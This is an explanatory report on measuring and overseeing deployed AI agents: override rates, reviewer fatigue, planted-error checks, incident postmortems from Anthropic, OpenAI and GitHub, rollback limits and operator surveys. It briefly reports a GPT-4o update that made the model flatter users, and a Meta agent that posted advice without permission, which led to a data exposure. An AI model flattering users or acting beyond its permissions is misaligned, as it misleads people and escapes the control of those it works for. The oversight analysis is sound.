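Suppose the shop picks its 2,000 reviews at random, so that about 160 of the decisions are wrong, and staff catch 60% of these. They catch 96 and miss 64. Staff override 160 decisions in total, so the other 64 overrides are of correct decisions. The share of correct decisions they override, w, is therefore 64 ÷ 1,840, or 3.5%. The override rate and the failure rate are both 8%, even though 40% of the overrides are mistakes.

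Now suppose overrides drop to 115 a day. At least three different changes could have caused this:

| Change | Wrong decisions among the 2,000 | Overrides | Wrong decisions that staff approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 160 | 64 |
| The agent makes half as many mistakes | 80 | 115 | 32 |
| Staff approve 28% of cases without reading them | 160 | 115 | 91 |
| Complex requests go to another team, leaving only simple ones | 80 | 115 | 32 |

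In the last row, the agent has not improved. It still gets 96% of simple requests right, but the reviewers no longer see difficult requests.

Task difficulty also complicates real comparisons. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex significantly faster than those from other coding agents. The paper suggests that developers may give Codex simpler, better-defined tasks, in which case faster merging is weak evidence of code quality.

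Override rates also depend on the type of decision. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans the same agent presents. A plan is easier to judge than a shell command and invites changes, and most of the commands are probably harmless.

### Fixing the denominator

Anthropic's figures count interruptions per turn, interventions per session and rejections per prompt, so they can't be compared directly. The refund shop could also mistakenly compare rates with different denominators in its own records. Its 160 overrides are 8% of reviewed decisions but 0.8% of all decisions. If it halved the number of reviews, the second figure would fall to 0.4% with no change in the agent or the staff.

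Rejections per action depend partly on how often users are asked for approval. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a classifier vets each action in place of the user, the default for new sessions on several paid plans. That would have lowered rejections per action even if users were just as strict about the prompts they still saw. Dividing rejections by reviewed decisions avoids this problem, provided that a person really did review them.

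The choice of cases can change the rate just as much. If the shop adopted the hand-over rule and sent staff the 2,000 decisions with the lowest stated confidence, the 420 failures among them would raise the override rate from 8% to about 15%, even if the agent was the same and staff were equally careful. To keep the rate comparable over time, the shop could reserve 500 of its daily reviews for randomly chosen requests and calculate the override rate from those alone. The smaller sample would widen the daily limits to 4.4% and 11.6%.

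The shop should also write down what counts as a review. A sensible definition counts only cases that a person opened and decided, not automatic approvals, questions from the agent or cases that timed out.

### Twice the output and thinner review

Reviewers' habits can change without anyone deciding to change them. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, output per developer had nearly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

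The merge rate stayed flat, and the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. From those two figures, a manager might have concluded that review was working as before. But the process had changed a great deal:

| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
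| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. If people still reviewed 89% of changes in early 2025, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

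He and colleagues argue that the merge rate is weak evidence of quality because the standard for merging may have changed. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after review, and they show no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But they would miss defects that take months to appear and code that works but is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on spending for coding tools.

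Workload seems to explain the lighter review better than special trust in AI does. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled AI-authored were no less likely to get a human review and took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in a wider sample of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this difference disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. In the group the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents don't fully explain the low rate.

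The refund shop has a more direct way to watch for this than the override rate. Its review software could record how long each case stays open and whether the reviewer looked at the order before approving. If the median time per case falls from 90 seconds to 20 as the queue grows, the shop has reason to doubt the approvals, whatever the override rate.

### Reviewers who approve dangerous actions

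Anthropic also measured how often people miss an obvious danger. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command, while Anthropic's auto mode classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had rejected. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

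With a sample of this size, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two points either way. The figure's relevance to ordinary work is less certain, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people protecting their own files may be more careful. Anthropic ran the study to decide whether to replace manual approval with its own product, so an independent replication would be valuable. The post doesn't report whether the timing of the command was randomized, so testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early.

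Even so, the result shows that an override rate may be a poor measure of how often an agent fails. Suppose the refund shop's staff caught only 13.6% of wrong decisions, and most of their 160 daily overrides reversed correct ones. If the agent's failure rate then doubled from 8% to 16%, the override rate would rise only from 8% to 8.5%. If staff caught 60% of wrong decisions, it would rise to 12.5%.

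### Lessons from banks and hospitals

Banks have used statistical models to help decide on loans for decades, and staff sometimes override them. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), or SR 11-7, told banks to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, and to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model if errors consistently fell outside thresholds the bank had set beforehand. On April 17, 2026, three US regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which keeps the idea of thresholds but does not discuss overrides. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) mentions a planned request for information on both kinds of AI, so US banks may later get guidance on agents.

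Two Gulf regulators have more specific rules. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) requires banks to document and justify each override. The teams that build and validate the model must then work out whether a weakness in it caused the override. Banks also can't ignore an approved model's output merely because it is commercially unwelcome. The Central Bank of Bahrain requires banks to identify overrides of credit ratings and track their performance separately.

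Separate tracking would suit the refund shop well and is easier there than in lending. A bank that refuses a loan its model had approved never finds out whether the borrower would have repaid. The shop's auditors already score the agent's original decision, whether or not a reviewer overrode it. If they found that only 60% of overrides were right, the shop would know its reviewers needed better instructions. Staff should also record a reason for each override, so that a goodwill refund doesn't count against an agent that applied the policy correctly.

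Hospital prescribing software checks a person's decisions instead of making its own. It shows an alert if it detects a possible danger in a doctor's prescription, and the doctor can override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Experts who examined the records judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

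Results from one of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues, show why the rate alone isn't enough:

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts about equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. An administrator who saw only the override rates would have treated the two as the same problem.

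A high override rate can also mean that the software is wrong. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs and found that only 7.3% of the alerts were clinically relevant, so overriding them was usually reasonable in this sample. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure doesn't describe alerts in general.

Fatigue tends to raise override rates in hospitals but lower them at the refund shop. A busy doctor overrides an alert to get on with the prescription, while a busy refund reviewer accepts the agent's decision to get on with the queue. An upper limit on the override rate might catch fatigue in a hospital, but on its own would miss it at the shop.

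### A two-sided threshold

The shop therefore needs both three-standard-error limits, 6.2% and 9.8%. With 2,000 reviews a day, the alert goes off when there are 123 or fewer overrides, or 197 or more.

If the agent's failure rate rises from 8% to 12% and staff catch 60% of wrong decisions, the override rate rises to 10.3%. That would set off the alert on about three days in four. The daily audit has a smaller sample, so it would do so on about one day in two, and its result would arrive later. The override rate is therefore a useful early signal as long as reviewers are paying attention.

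If staff approve 28% of cases unread, the expected 115 overrides a day would set off the lower alert on about four days in five. If they approve 10% unread, the override rate falls only to 7.2%, and the alert would take about four weeks on average to go off. A CUSUM chart of the daily rate would catch this smaller change sooner.

At an 8% baseline, the formula puts the lower limit below zero when there are fewer than 104 reviews a day, so even a day with no overrides would not breach it. Teams with fewer reviews should pool them over a week or a month.

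Differences between reviewers can also make the daily rate vary more than the formula predicts. If one person overrides 12% of cases and another 4%, a shift change can be mistaken for a change in the agent. The shop should assign cases to reviewers at random and chart each person's rate separately. For a reviewer who handles 1,000 cases in a week, the band around an 8% baseline would be 5.4% to 10.6%. With random assignment, easier cases can't explain why one reviewer overrides 3% while colleagues override 8%, though the colleagues may be the ones making the mistakes.

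Setting a target for the override rate would make it a less reliable measure of how well the agent works. If managers rewarded a low rate, staff could meet the target by approving everything.

### Telling careless review from a better agent

When overrides fall below 6.2%, the shop needs to find out which of the three causes is responsible. One way is a blind second review, in which another person decides a random sample of the approved cases from the same documents, without knowing what the agent or the first reviewer decided.

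*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* sampled 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys, including 200 from doctors who overrode warnings especially often. The reviewers who judged the overrides were only partly blinded, because they knew the sample might include such doctors, though not how often any individual doctor overrode warnings. Their agreement, measured by the kappa statistic, was 0.93.

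Kappa is useful because two reviewers who agree on most cases may do so by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two refund reviewers each rejected a random 8% of cases, they would agree on 0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 85% of them by chance. Two reviewers who each rejected 8% of cases and agreed on 95% would therefore have a kappa of only about 0.66.

For the refund agent, a second review of 400 approved decisions would be enough to tell whether staff were approving cases unread. If overrides fell to 115 because the agent had improved or the queue had become easier, 32 of the 1,885 approved decisions would be wrong, and the sample would contain about 7 of them. If staff were approving cases unread, 91 would be wrong, and the sample would contain about 19. To distinguish a better agent from an easier queue, the shop should compare override rates within each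 type of request. If the rate for simple requests is unchanged and complex ones have disappeared from the queue, the agent hasn't improved.

The other method is to plant known errors. The shop takes wrong decisions that its auditors found in the past, changes the customers' details and adds 40 of them a day to the review queue. The payment system must block these refunds even if staff approve them. If staff normally catch 60% of planted errors, the lower limit for the catch rate over a week's 280 errors is about 51%. If staff began to approve 28% of cases unread, the catch rate would fall to about 43%, and the shop would almost certainly notice within the week. A single day's 40 errors would be too few to detect this drop reliably, because the daily limit would be 37%, which is below the new catch rate.

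The shop has to leave planted cases out of the override rate, because the 24 that staff catch on an average day would raise it from 8% to 9%. It should also spread the cases over the working day, since Anthropic's testers did much worse after many prompts. The catch rate will be realistic only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the agent's real ones. A reviewer might catch every $8,000 refund for a pair of socks but miss a refund sent to the wrong member of a family. Old audit failures are a good source of planted errors, but they include only the kinds that auditors already recognise, so the shop should keep adding new kinds as the blind second reviews find them.

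## Incident reports on detection and rollback times

The shop's limits on audits and overrides help only if someone notices a breach and can act on it in time. Incident reports, in which companies describe a fault after fixing it, are the main public evidence of how long this takes. Two from Anthropic are especially useful because they give dates for six faults that lowered the quality of a model's work without taking the service down.

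### Six faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the servers that run Claude. Some requests to Sonnet 4 got worse answers because they went to servers set up for very long inputs. A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious syntax errors into code. A bug in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, sometimes made the model discard the most likely next word.

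Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers changes to the company's coding agent in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons. A bug then deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. Later, a new line in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) limited the length of its replies.

| Fault | Start | Discovery | Revert or fix | Duration | Traffic affected |
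|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Aug 5, 2025 | User reports; investigation from late August | Sept 4, complete on Anthropic's own platform by Sept 16 | 30 to 42 days | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Output corruption | Aug 25, 2025 | Same investigation | Sept 2 | 8 days | Share not published |
| Compiler fault | Aug 25 or 26, 2025 | Same investigation | Sept 4 (Haiku 3.5), Sept 12 (Opus 3) | 9 to 18 days | Share not published |
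| Lower default effort | Mar 4, 2026 | User complaints soon after release | Apr 7 | 34 days | Users who kept the default, which was most of them |
| Lost reasoning | Mar 26, 2026 | User reports; over a week to confirm the cause | Apr 10 | 15 days | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Prompt line | Apr 16, 2026 | Broader evaluations during the investigation | Apr 20 | 4 days | Three models; share not published |

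Misrouting affected a larger share of users than the 0.8% figure suggests. About 30% of Claude Code users who made requests during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. An agent makes many requests per task, so if each had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a task with 20 requests would have about a 15% chance of at least one misrouted request. Anthropic's routing also tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so a user whose request was misrouted could get bad answers repeatedly.

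### Why tests, canaries and staff use missed them

Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, spot checks by engineers and canary releases, which go to a small group of users first. In 2025 the benchmarks did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and a benchmark that scores only the final result gives full marks when it does. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

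The postmortem doesn't report what the canary groups showed, but a canary is unlikely to reveal a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, because only about the same share of the canary's requests would be affected. A routine load-balancing change on August 29, not a new model, made the misrouting serious. Complaints jumped that day, but engineers did not immediately connect them to the change. Plotting every configuration change on the same chart as the complaints might have shortened the search.

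The bug that deleted reasoning was missed by human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and Anthropic's own staff when they used the product. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, a condition few tests would reproduce. An internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the product displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version that customers have. When it reran its code-review tool on the faulty changes with the related code repositories as context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not, though a single bug is little evidence about either model.

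Anthropic tested the prompt line for weeks and found no decline. After complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The line had gone live on the same day as Opus 4.7, so Anthropic had no earlier production data from that model to compare against.

The lower effort setting is a different case, because the tests did detect that it slightly reduced intelligence. They also showed much shorter waits, and Anthropic judged the tradeoff worthwhile, but users disagreed.

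In both postmortems, Anthropic credits users' reports with helping it find the faults. Specific, reproducible examples were especially helpful, partly because privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. But the first complaints in August 2025 looked like normal variation, and Anthropic didn't open its investigation until late in the month.

According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. The postmortem does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she reported fit the faults it describes. InfoQ also quotes a user who points out that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but goes unnoticed in an automated pipeline. The refund agent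 has a similar weakness, because customers will complain about refunds that are too small but few will complain about ones that are too large.

### Whether better thresholds would have caught them

A simple count would probably have been enough to detect the output corruption. Suppose the refund agent's replies to English-speaking customers contain a stray foreign character once every five days. An alert set to go off at three such replies in a day would give a false alarm about once every two and a half years. A fault that corrupted one reply in 2,000 would produce about ten a day, so the alert would almost certainly go off on the first day. The success rate would fall by at most 0.05 percentage points, too little for any audit to detect. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

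A limit on overall success would have missed the misrouting for most of August, because the shop's daily audit takes about 200 days to detect even a fault that halves success on 0.8% of requests. If the same fault affected 16% of requests, it would lower overall success by about 7 points and breach the daily limit almost at once. If someone had thought to count the short requests arriving at the long-input servers, the count would probably have revealed the problem weeks earlier, because it should have been close to zero.

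The compiler fault was much harder to catch. It appeared only with certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), and its behavior changed with unrelated factors such as whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it, and engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Evaluations on an idle test server could have passed indefinitely. Running the same tests continuously on production servers of each hardware type and comparing the results would have had the best chance of catching the fault. Anthropic has promised continuous evaluations on its production systems.

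A separate chart of sessions resumed after an hour would have been far more sensitive to the deleted reasoning than an overall chart. Choosing segments in advance is usually guesswork, but here the segment was already known because Anthropic had designed the change to act on exactly those sessions. Similarly, when the refund shop makes a change meant for gift returns, it makes sense to chart those returns separately for the first few weeks. The bug also caused repeated cache misses, so the system had to process text again instead of reusing stored results. Anthropic believes this explains the complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. A limit on cache misses, which are an ordinary server measurement, might therefore have caught a fault in the agent's reasoning.

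The prompt line needed a larger and broader test before release. A test needs about 1,500 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 92% to 89% at the usual 5% significance level. It also needs tasks that reveal the fall, and Anthropic's original set showed no fall. In production, the refund shop would detect a three-point fall after about four days, which is as long as the prompt line was live. Coding agents have no audit as clear as the refund shop's.

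Only a threshold for user dissatisfaction, set in advance, could have shortened the month of lower default effort. Before restoring the old setting, Anthropic tried notices and a clearer effort selector, but most users stayed on the default.

### Four phases and their clocks

The time between a fault and full recovery has four phases: detection, decision, revert and repair. The decision phase includes diagnosis, and repair means correcting the harm already done.

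OpenAI published a fairly complete timeline of its withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the release to Thursday, April 24, and Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, then began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the quick prompt change was valuable even though it only partly fixed the problem.

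Tighter limits on OpenAI's existing measures would not have stopped this release, because offline evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive trial. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. A customer-satisfaction score could mislead the refund shop in the same way, since customers would give high ratings to an agent that approved every claim.

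GitHub, a company that hosts software code, publishes times to the minute. Its Copilot products include a coding agent.

| Incident | Detection | Decision and revert or fix | After the revert or fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 2 days after full release | Rollback began the next day and took about 24 hours | Repair not described |
| GitHub Pages, April 13, 2026 | 53 minutes | 44 minutes | None reported |
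| GitHub project boards, April 20, 2026 | Up to 3 hours | Fix in place 4.6 hours after the start | 14 hours of repair |
| Copilot model list, May 26, 2026 | 24 minutes, including the revert | Included in detection | 61 minutes until caches expired |

GitHub was slow to detect the April 13 incident because errors rose gradually and it had no suitable alert. GitHub (2026) says the incident lasted 39 minutes, but the errors lasted 97. The shorter figure starts when the company opened the incident, after most of the detection delay. The report also says GitHub's coding agent had delays on April 9 from 09:05 to 19:05 UTC, which is ten hours, but the heading gives 25 minutes. Operators who compare their own recovery times with published ones should check when each measurement starts.

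Reverting a change does not always end a fault. The May 26 rollback was complete by 15:34, but users still saw the effects until stored copies of the faulty data expired (GitHub, 2026). On April 23, a configuration rollback had no effect, and engineers had to restart the affected servers. In August, engineers rolled back a release but found that its contents had not caused the fault. Replacing running copies of the program had briefly reduced capacity at one site and overloaded the others (GitHub, 2026). Rollback works best when the faulty code is controlled by a feature flag, a switch that turns code on or off without a new release. Copilot recovered immediately after GitHub reverted a feature flag in September 2025 (GitHub, 2025).

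In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an internal agent to analyse a colleague's question on a company forum, and the agent posted its answer there without permission. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and exposed sensitive company and user data to staff who were not authorised to see it. Changing the agent's version could not have ended the exposure. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* puts the exposure at nearly two hours, while ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts it at over two. Both articles rely on reporting by The Information, so the timing is less certain than it would be in a company postmortem.

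Meta told reporters that nobody had misused user data. According to Futurism's *Panic Stations*, Meta's spokesperson also stressed that the agent had made no technical changes itself. This is a weak defence of the agent, whose unauthorized post started the incident, but it matters for recovery. Reverting the agent would have left the data exposed, because a person had changed who could access it.

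### Incidents that never reach the public

These cases can't provide an average detection delay. Companies tend to publish a detailed postmortem when customers have already noticed a problem, and Anthropic says it doesn't usually share so much technical detail. Public databases add few cases beyond those journalists have found. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), for example, is an AI-generated summary based on a news article. Faults that an operator reverted within ten minutes are probably missing, and so are faults that nobody discovered.

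Internal records are less selective. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's incident database from June 2020 to February 2024 for *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. Customers or engineers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The monitors' false-alarm rate was also higher in generative AI services, at 11.0% against 3.8%. Of the severe incidents the team studied in depth, 14.5% involved invalid output that the service returned without an error, and engineers used a rollback in only 15.2%.

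Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, so better monitoring may have since narrowed the gap. A later Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), found that monitors caught about 74% of 156 severe incidents between April and June 2025 before a customer reported them. But about 74% of those incidents also produced a general server error, the kind of fault that monitors catch most easily. Recovery was still slow, with a quarter of the incidents taking more than about 32 hours from start to mitigation in April and more than about 49 hours in May. Both studies cover the services that run models, not the agents built on them, and neither could include faults that went unnoticed.

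### What an hour costs the refund shop

Suppose a faulty release lowers the refund agent's success rate from 92% to 80%. At 833 requests an hour, the fault adds 833 × 0.12 = 100 failures an hour. For a constant fault:

extra failures = extra failures per hour × (detection delay + decision time + rollback time)

The formula slightly overstates the harm if traffic moves to the old version in stages.

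| Time spent | Extra failures |
|---|---|
| One day undetected | 2,400 |
| Ten-minute rollback | 17 |
| Four-hour rollback | 400 |

If detection takes a day, replacing the four-hour rollback with the ten-minute one reduces total failures by only 14%, from 2,800 to about 2,417. Halving the detection delay would prevent 1,200 failures. But if an alert goes off within fifteen minutes, almost all the failures happen during the four-hour rollback. The shop should therefore measure both detection and rollback times before deciding which to improve.

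The daily audit would almost certainly catch a fall this large, but only after a day's results were in. Monitoring overrides is faster. If staff review cases evenly around the clock and catch 60% of wrong decisions, the override rate rises from 8% to about 15%. The three-standard-error limit for a four-hour period is 42 overrides out of 333 reviews, and a period entirely within the fault would breach it almost nine times in ten. The shop would usually know within eight hours, after at most 800 extra failures instead of 2,400.

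Decision time is easy to overlook because it involves no technology. An alert at 2 a.m. is little use if the engineer on duty has to wake a manager for permission to revert. The shop can shorten this phase by agreeing in advance who may order a rollback and on what evidence.

### Reverting the version and undoing its actions

Rolling back doesn't recover money the agent paid by mistake or pay the customers it wrongly refused. After eight hours at 80% success, the agent has made about 6,670 decisions, of which 1,330 are wrong. The fault caused about 800 of these errors, and the rest would have happened anyway. If the shop doesn't know which decisions the fault affected, it has to recheck all 6,670, which costs about $27,000 at $4 a review. If it knows that the fault affected only orders in foreign currencies, it can recheck just those. The record of each decision should include the versions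 of the model, prompt and tools, so that staff can list every refund decision made with the faulty combination.

The two kinds of mistake also need different repairs. The shop can pay a wrongly refused refund late, with an apology. To recover an overpayment, it has to ask the customer to return money, and the lost goodwill will often outweigh the value of the refund.

Delaying payment can avoid much of this. If the shop held each approved refund for eight hours before sending it to the bank, it could cancel most of the wrong payments from a fault it detected within that time. Few customers would notice, since a card refund can take days to arrive anyway. The hold would not help with other effects, such as a message that has already told a customer to throw the goods away.

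Repair can take longer than all the earlier stages of an incident. On April 20, an encoding error prevented new issues from appearing on GitHub's project boards. The fix was in place at 15:04 UTC, but repairing the affected boards took until 05:04 the next morning. A second attempt may also be necessary. A Copilot outage in March 2026 recurred because the first had not been fully fixed, according to GitHub (2026).

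### Gradual release

In a gradual release, the new version handles a small share of traffic first, and the share grows only if the results are good. If the faulty refund agent had started with 5% of requests, it would have caused 120 extra failures a day instead of 2,400.

The smaller share also makes the fault harder to detect. If the shop audits each version in proportion to its traffic, only 20 of the 400 daily audits come from the new version, and a comparison with the old one detects the 12-point fall on about one day in four. If the shop instead audits 200 requests from each version, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.7 points, the limit is 8.1 points, and the chance of detecting the fall on the first day is about 87%. However, the limit for the old version is wider during the trial because the shop audits fewer of its requests.

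The comparison works best if the shop assigns customers to the versions at random and compares results from the same days. A sale or holiday then changes the mix of requests for both versions equally. Trying the new version on staff orders first would be less informative because employees don't shop like customers.

Small regressions will still get through. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point fall with a threshold of three standard errors, the shop would need about 23,000 audits of each version, which would take almost four months at 200 a day. Larger tests before release and a CUSUM chart afterwards are better suited to catching small regressions.

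Some faults also appear only over time or at scale. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning appeared only after an idle hour, and a wrong refund may become apparent only when a bank statement arrives. Each stage should last longer than failures usually take to appear. Engineers call this wait a soak period, and Anthropic has promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce intelligence. The traffic-balancing mechanism behind GitHub's April 23 incident had gone through a progressive rollout, but it failed only under a particular pattern of load.

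### A limit on rollback time

An operator can set a limit on rollback time by working backwards from the harm it will accept. Let H be the largest acceptable number of extra failures in one incident and r the number the fault adds per hour. Then

rollback time ≤ H ÷ r − detection delay − decision time

Suppose the refund shop accepts 1,000 extra failures, which at $50 each cost $50,000, and allows half an hour for the decision.

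| Success falls from 92% to | Extra failures per hour | Detection delay | Time left for rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 767 | 30 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 80% | 100 | 8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 89% | 25 | 4 days | None |

The shop should set its limit at 18 minutes, the strictest one that a rollback can meet. For the three-point fall, even an instant rollback would come too late, because 2,400 extra failures have occurred by the time the shop detects the fall. In that case, the shop has to audit more requests or accept more harm. Gradual release relaxes the limit during a trial, since even a total failure on 5% of traffic adds only 38 failures an hour, but not for faults that begin after full release, such as a change to the order database.

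The shop needs drills to measure its rollback time and compare it with this limit. In a drill, the person on duty orders a real rollback to the previous version, and the shop measures the time until that version handles every new request. The shop should take the end time from the version recorded in each trace, not from the deployment tool's completion message. InfoQ mentions a user who claimed to find the length instructions in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The claim is unconfirmed, but recording the prompt version with each task would settle such a question within minutes.

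A drill should include the usual causes of delay, such as expired credentials, cached settings and conversations that began under the newer version. It should also test whether the old version still works with the current tools and refund policy. If the order database's format has changed since the last release, a fast rollback could replace one fault with another. For the same reason, the shop should check a sample of the old version's decisions during the drill before moving all traffic back to it.

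Ten drills in a row under 18 minutes are encouraging, but at 95% confidence they are still compatible with about one rollback in four taking longer. The shop should therefore vary the hour and the person on duty, repeat the drill whenever the release process changes, and treat any result above 18 minutes as a breach. It also needs a plan for when the rollback fails. Stopping the agent would prevent further wrong payments, but staff can handle only about 83 requests an hour, so the queue would grow by 750 an hour until a working version was back.

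## Surveys and reviews of what operators monitor

The refund shop audits random requests, charts its staff's overrides and rehearses its rollbacks. A survey, a government report and a literature review, all from 2026, give some idea of how much real operators do the same.

### How operators check their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is based on 306 survey responses from people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams, all collected between April and November 2025. The main results come from the 86 responses that concerned agents in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so some results rest on far fewer answers.

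| Finding | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| People check the agent's outputs | 74% | 23 of 31 |
| A language model grades the outputs | 52% | 16 of 31 |
| Fixed rules check the outputs | 42% | 13 of 31 |
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 41 of 60 |
| Users can wait minutes or longer for a result | 66% | 35 of 53 |
| "Core technical performance" is the biggest challenge | 38% | 11 of 29 |

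Pan and colleagues advertised the survey at a Berkeley summit on agents, at a meetup, in an online course and on social media, so the respondents were not a random sample of operators. For the interviews, they started with large technology companies in their own professional network and then widened the search. They acknowledge that their own contacts are probably overrepresented, and they advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Even in a random sample, 23 out of 31 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 57% to 86%.

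According to the abstract, 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". But respondents could choose several methods, so the figure is the share who use human evaluation, not the share who rely on it most. It also doesn't separate checks before launch from checks in production.

Every interviewed team that used a language model as a grader also had people review outputs. The grader gives each output a confidence score, experts check those with low scores, and people also check a random sample of those with high scores. The random sample is the only part of this process that can reveal failures that received high scores. The refund shop could use the same arrangement to get more value from its 400 daily audits.

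Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark and relied instead on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. A team without a benchmark has no pre-launch success rate to compare with production, so it probably can't calculate a task-success gap. Some teams had good reasons for not having one. For example, one team made voice agents whose tools and dialogue differed for every client, so a standard test was impractical.

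Many teams limit the damage a failure can do instead of measuring failures precisely. Besides the limit on steps, 16 of the 20 teams had their agents follow a workflow set in advance. One agent that investigates outages can read production systems and write reports for engineers, but can't change anything. Fifteen of the 20 agents did not need to respond in real time, so they could wait for a person. These limits may have loosened since 2025, as Claude Code's switch to auto mode suggests.

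Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle to developing agents, but the survey supports this only loosely, because the category that 11 people ranked first, "core technical performance", also includes speed, scalability and computing resources. The interviews are better evidence, since teams described incomplete tests, more errors on complex tasks, and trouble connecting agents to older systems.

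Some of the interviewed teams kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade had broken their agents' workflows. This gives them something to revert to, but none of the study's 13 findings covers rollback time, override rates or calibration.

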